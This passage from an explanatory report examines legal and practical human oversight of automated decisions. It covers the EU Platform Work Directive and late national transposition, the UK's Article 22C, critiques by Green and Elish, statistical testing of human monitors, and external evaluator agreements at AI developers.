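The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers companies that organize work through apps, such as ride-hailing and food delivery services. It applies to automated systems that assign jobs, set pay or suspend accounts, so an automated dispatch system could be covered even if the AI Act did not class it as high-risk. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists human review of significant decisions and the ability to contest them among the main rights.

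Under Article 10 of the directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers. Workers' representatives must be involved in the evaluation and receive the results. Such an evaluation might find a small fall in income, like the possible one in DiDi's City V, but it would have to compare earnings with and without the system. Workers could also lose income for up to two years before the evaluation took place.

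The directive requires the people who oversee these systems to have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act includes no such protection, which matters because monitors may have to make decisions that cost their employer money.

Most workers can't yet rely on these rules, because most EU governments missed the December 2, 2026 deadline to pass the national laws that the directive requires. On December 1, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia, out of 27 member states, had done so. On December 3, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the number at four. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which is one of the countries tagged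 in a Hungarian report on the same count, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

In the other 23 countries, a driver generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Existing data protection and employment law still applies, and governments that remain late risk fines. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli.

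### The UK rule on automated decisions

Article 22C of the United Kingdom's data protection rules, in force since February 2026, applies when an organization uses personal data to make a significant decision about someone "based solely on automated processing." The organization must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in making it. For example, if an app closes a driver's account by itself, the safeguards in Article 22C apply. If the app recommends closing the account and a manager considers the case and has a real choice, they don't apply, even if the manager is poorly trained and the recommendation is wrong. If the manager just clicks "approve," the involvement is not meaningful and the safeguards should still apply.

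The driver can't easily tell which of these happened, and the company has a reason to describe a quick click as a review. Dutch tax officials reviewed risk scores without knowing the reasons for them. A British agency whose officials did the same might argue that they were meaningfully involved and that Article 22C did not apply. The agency would still have other data protection duties, but the people affected would lose the right to human intervention.

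Article 22C also does not specify in detail what skills the person who intervenes must have. It gives individuals a remedy after a decision but does not require anyone to watch for patterns across thousands of decisions.

### The case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. The policies then give false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that person for mistakes.

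In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The Tempe crash partly fits this description, because a court convicted the operator while prosecutors did not charge Uber, despite the company's safety failures. But the operator had been watching a phone instead of the road, so the blame was not entirely misplaced.

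One reply to Elish is that the AI Act puts the duty on the organization. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and it can't satisfy the article by naming an employee who lacks training or authority. This helps only if regulators examine the working conditions as well as the employee's mistake, as the investigators of the Tempe crash did. The monitor could still face discipline from an employer or criminal charges.

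Green's evidence also concerns government decisions, in which an official often sees only a score and has little time. Human monitors with clear alarms, a reliable fallback and practice with failures may do better. The intensive-care doctors stopped most of the dangerous recommendations they saw, though the recommendations were extreme. Green does not propose simply removing people, but would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. These requirements seem reasonable for any system whose main safety argument is that a person monitors it.

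Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier raise a narrower objection in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). The Act makes the provider responsible for helping human monitors stay aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on how the deployer organizes the work. For example, a software company can add an on-screen warning but has no control over how many patients a nurse is assigned. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that official standards should refer to current research on the bias.

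### Testing whether oversight works

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists and experiments for testing compliance. A checklist is cheap but may record only that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course. An experiment can measure whether people stop bad decisions, but it costs more and may need repeating when the system or the work changes.

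Langer, Baum and Nadine Schlicker propose using signal detection theory, a method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general tendency to raise an alarm. Its standard measure is

d′ = z(share of bad decisions stopped) − z(share of good decisions stopped)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intensive-care doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a score of 0.95 − (−0.55) = 1.5. A monitor who stopped 83% of both kinds would score 0. A regulator that required only a high rate of stopping bad decisions would pass both the doctors and this monitor, so it needs to measure unnecessary stops too.

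Testing an individual monitor takes many trials. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a monitor catches more than 90% of a given kind of failure. The monitor would have to catch all 29 failures in a 29-failure test, because someone who catches exactly 90% would do so less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If the regulator allowed one miss, the test would need 46 failures. Each doctor in the intensive-care simulation saw only two unsafe recommendations, which was enough to study the group but too few to certify any individual.

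A company could spread such tests over a year by inserting simulated failures into ordinary shifts, as long as nothing acted on them. This would also test attention when failures are rare, which a one-day experiment can't do well. If a policy changes every two hours, the company would have to test monitors on kinds of failure rather than on each version.

### Voluntary arrangements at AI companies

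In late 2026, some AI developers began giving outsiders more access than the law requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, an independent evaluator, would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In METR's November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

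OpenAI has agreements with four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The assessors may be able to see training methods and internal incidents that outsiders would learn about months later, if at all. But they depend on OpenAI for access and can't order it to stop a system.

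The White House has obtained broader promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by January 31, 2027.

These commitments apply to a few large companies, not to the organizations that use their systems. An auditor might find that a developer tests its models carefully without learning whether a hospital using one has a doctor who understands it and can switch it off. The commitments also don't cover the many smaller companies that build RL systems for factories, shops and buildings.
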